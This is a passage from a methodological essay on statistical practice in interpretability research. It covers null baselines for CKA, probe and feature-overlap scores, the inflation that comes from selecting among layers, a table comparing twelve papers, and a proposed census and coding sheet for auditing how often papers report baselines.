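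A keyword count of null baselines would have the same problem, since researchers have no common name for them. Hewitt and Liang call theirs a control task. A search for "permutation test" would miss the random mixtures of neurons in Gurnee and colleagues' study.

Reading the paper may not be enough either. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that reads a project's report and runs its code. They tested it on 30 mechanistic interpretability projects, 20 produced by AI agents and 10 by people. The agent's checklist includes effect sizes and statistical significance. About 93% of the projects failed at least one item on reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one on coherence.

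These failure rates are hard to interpret, because the agent evaluated each project three times and an item passed only if it passed every time. Suppose the agent wrongly fails an item in 5% of runs, independently each time. With 11 items on reproducibility and three runs, a flawless project would still have an 82% chance of at least one failure. This is the same selection inflation that comes from searching over many layers, but here it comes from checking many items. The agent agreed with human experts on 81% to 89% of judgements, but only one expert assessed each project, so the study could not measure how often two experts would agree.

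Its examples are more useful than its rates. In one project, the validation code checked only whether an item was on a list, not whether the task was valid. In another, the rules for selecting data were discovered only when someone tried to reproduce the result. Similarly, a permutation test can go wrong if the script chooses the best layer before shuffling, and the published description may not include this detail.

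### "Not stated" and "not done"

Murphy and colleagues observe that researchers continued to publish results using biased CKA after a debiased version was available. They also note that studies using CKA to compare networks with brains, or to make networks more brain-like, do not specify that they used the debiased version. They describe two such studies, one by Han and colleagues (2023) that tested whether CKA could identify the correct model of simulated brain data, and one by Dapello and colleagues (2023) that used CKA in training to make networks resemble a monkey's visual cortex.

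Neither paper describes its CKA estimator, so it is unclear which one either group used. Without knowing the estimator, a reader who knows n and d still cannot work out the chance level of a CKA score. Two papers are too few to show how common this omission is.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) examines 25 published comparisons that test whether models for tabular data use semantic content, and codes whether each control supports the claim. Among 18 comparisons in one group, one control met all three of the paper's requirements, 11 failed at least one, and 6 were indeterminate because the published description left out something essential. Counting those 6 as failures would have raised the failure rate from 61% to 94%, and dropping them would have raised it to 92%. The paper keeps them as a separate category and says that its counts do not estimate how common unsupported controls are elsewhere.

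### Twelve papers compared

The same distinctions apply to papers on representational similarity, probes and shared features. The table covers twelve of these papers, chosen for their influence or to represent a method. "Not done" means the paper's procedure shows that the item was not done, "not stated" means the paper does not mention it, and a dash means the item is unresolved. One sentence is enough to confirm that a paper has a baseline, but ruling one out requires searching the appendices and code.

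| Paper | Score and estimator | n | d | Null or control | Correction for selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues (2017) | SVCCA, mean correlation | Varies | Varies | — | — |
| Kornblith and colleagues (2019) | Linear CKA, debiased version added later | — | Varies | Layers whose correct match is known | Not needed in the layer-matching test |
| Huh and colleagues (2024) | Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 1,024 | Varies | — | Not done for the raw maximum over layer pairs |
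| Gurnee and colleagues (2024) | Highest correlation between neurons | 100 million tokens | 98,304 neurons | Random mixtures of neurons | Baseline repeats the search |
| Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) | SVCCA | 21, 51 and 228 feature pairs in three groups | — | Shuffled pairing | — |
| Paulo and Belrose (2025) | Cosine of matched features | 32,768 features | 768 | Random baseline not done | Fixed cutoff of 0.7 |
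| Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) | Probe AUC | 2 to 1,024 training examples | 3,584 | Ordinary probes | Separate validation data |
| Nguyen and colleagues (2025) | Probe AUC | — | 8,192 | Random direction and simple text properties | Not done for the choice among 80 layers |
| Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) | Probe AUC on held-out data | 1 to 10 positive training examples | — | — | Layer fixed, but average taken over the best five probe types |
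| Basu and colleagues (2026) | Probe AUC, cross-validated | 400 | 3,584 | Text-only baseline not stated | — |
| Sharma and colleagues (2026) | Subspace overlap | — | 3,584 and 4,096 | Random subspaces | — |
| Nadaf (2026) | Subspace overlap | 48 questions | 5,120 | Random subspaces, style and topic controls | Layers pooled and one limit fixed in advance |

A yes-or-no code for whether a paper reports a baseline would omit most of the important information in this table. Paulo and Belrose would be coded "no", although their high cutoff makes a random baseline almost unnecessary. Sharma and colleagues' random subspaces and Nadaf's style controls would both be coded "yes", although the style controls are a far harder test.

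The table cannot show how often published claims report a baseline, because its papers are not a representative sample. It covers influential papers, which are not typical, and favors those that discuss their controls at length, because they supply the details needed to fill in a row. These two effects could bias a percentage in either direction, and filling in the dashes would not correct that bias.

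### What reporting guidelines ask for

Machine learning conferences already ask authors about statistics. A checklist reproduced in *Rollout Cards* (2026) asks whether a paper reports error bars or other appropriate information about statistical significance. Authors can answer yes if they give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for their main claims, none of which has to involve a null baseline for similarity. The answers are also a poor basis for a count, since *Rollout Cards* answers yes but reports no error bars, on the reasonable ground that its re-grading of existing results involves no randomness.

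Lan, Oozeer and colleagues recommend running the method on null baselines and checking that the result gets worse. They want the research community to work out the details by developing standards on a shared reviewing platform. As it stands, the guideline is easy to satisfy. Even standard CKA on Murphy and colleagues' fMRI data would pass, because shuffling lowered the score slightly. A useful rule would also take into account how large the null score is.

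Lin and Liu want conferences to add five requirements for causal claims. Authors would say in the abstract whether the claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, offer a test or sensitivity analysis for each core assumption, and explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails. For a similarity score, the list would naturally include the assumption that the samples are exchangeable.

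van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, offer the most specific checklist, for automated scores of how interpretable a sparse-autoencoder feature is. They varied the text corpus, the random draw of example texts, the model that writes the explanations and the wording of the explanations. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the autoencoder did. With a new random draw from the same corpus, the ten best-scoring features often overlapped with the previous ten no more than chance would predict.

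They ask authors to report the corpus, how they sampled examples, the number of draws, the explainer model and at least one measure of stability. One option is the Jaccard overlap between two top-ten lists divided by its chance value. A ratio of at least 2 passes, which is a low threshold. In a pool of 250 features, roughly the number they aimed for, two unrelated top-ten lists have an average Jaccard score of about 0.02. A single shared feature gives 0.053, or about 2.5 times chance. Unrelated lists share at least one feature about a third of the time, so a researcher who compares only two draws would often pass by luck. Averaging over many pairs of draws makes a lucky pass much less likely.

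A stability check also cannot replace a null baseline, because the high scores that Heap and colleagues obtained from random transformers could be stable.

*Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) re-analyses an audit of interpretability methods in genomics. The audit's second guideline requires a comparison with a random baseline, but the audit did not correct its own recovery rates for chance. The re-analysis did so, using values read off a published plot. The uncorrected rates depended partly on how the tasks were designed. The re-analysis agrees with the audit's diagnosis and concludes that lack of awareness is not the problem.

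### A census that could answer the question

A census of how often papers report a baseline should select them without regard to whether they report one. It could start from every paper published in a fixed period at the main machine learning and natural language processing conferences, as well as preprints and the online venues where much interpretability work appears. A paper would qualify if it used a similarity, probe or overlap score to support a claim about a model's representations. The search should not use terms such as "control", "chance" or "permutation".

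*The novelty exposed* (2026) built such a frame on a small scale. It started with the 171 language-model designs in a widely used software library, found 64 eligible technical reports, and drew a random sample of 40, stratified by year. For a share near 50%, a random sample of 40 from a very large literature has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Because these 40 came from only 64, the margin is about 10 points. The interpretability literature is much larger, so a margin of 7 points there would take about 200 papers.

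*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) provides part of a sampling frame for auditing probing studies. It reviewed 337 papers on what language models know about syntax and published a database with 32 coded variables, including several on the methods of probing studies. An auditor could add a column for null baselines. The audit would mostly describe an earlier period, because 58% of the results in the database come from BERT and its variants, and the number of probing studies on BERT-like models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023. The review also stops in July 2025 and covers only syntax.

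The coders then have to agree on which claims to code. In *The novelty exposed*, two language models listed the claims in each report, and after matching, 51 claims appeared on both lists and 53 on only one. If each coder picks the claims, an audit will therefore measure differences in picking as well as in coding. It would be better to fix one main claim per paper first, ideally with the methods section hidden. This also avoids double counting. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, claims from the same paper tended to resemble each other, and judging by the width of the confidence interval, the 185 claims carried about as much information as a little over 100 independent ones.

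For each claim, the coders would fill in a sheet like the one below, marking each item as reported, not done, not stated or not needed. Authors could use the same list as a reporting checklist.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Estimator | Exact version of the score, such as standard or debiased CKA, and the software |
| Samples | n, and the number of independent groups, such as templates or conversations |
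| Dimensions | d, the effective dimension, and any clipping or truncation |
| Null | Shuffled pairing or labels, random directions, untrained network, matched control or text-only baseline |
| Null scores | Average, spread and number of repetitions |
| Shuffling unit | Single rows or whole groups |
| Selection | Number of layers and settings searched, and whether the null repeats the search |
| Claim | Any relationship, an effect of training, or one particular property |
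| Location | Main text, appendix or code |

The list of nulls needs a category for less common designs, such as the partly trained checkpoints in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. It also needs a "not needed" category, because a paper should not lose marks for not rederiving the known chance level of a held-out AUC.

Two people should code every paper independently, with a quotation and page number for each entry, as *The novelty exposed* requires of its AI coders. AI coders would make a larger census feasible, but agreement between them is weak evidence of accuracy, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. People would need to check a random subset. No person had checked the coding in *The novelty exposed* when it appeared.

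Coding errors can substantially bias the estimated share of papers that report a baseline, especially when few papers do. Suppose 10% of papers report a suitable null, and coders misclassify 10% of the papers with one and 10% of the papers without one. They would then record a null in 18% of papers, nearly twice the true share. A larger sample would narrow the confidence interval around 18% without moving it towards 10%. The auditor could estimate the error rates and correct for them by mixing in papers with known answers without the coders' knowledge.

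The result should be a range if many entries remain "not stated". For example, if 60 of 200 papers report a null baseline, 40 clearly did not run one, and 100 do not say, then between 30% and 80% ran one. Checking the code and writing to the authors could narrow that range.

Even a good census of published papers would show only how many report a baseline. To find out how often a missing baseline changes a conclusion, researchers would have to take a random sample of the papers that don't report one, obtain the activations and compute the null baseline themselves.
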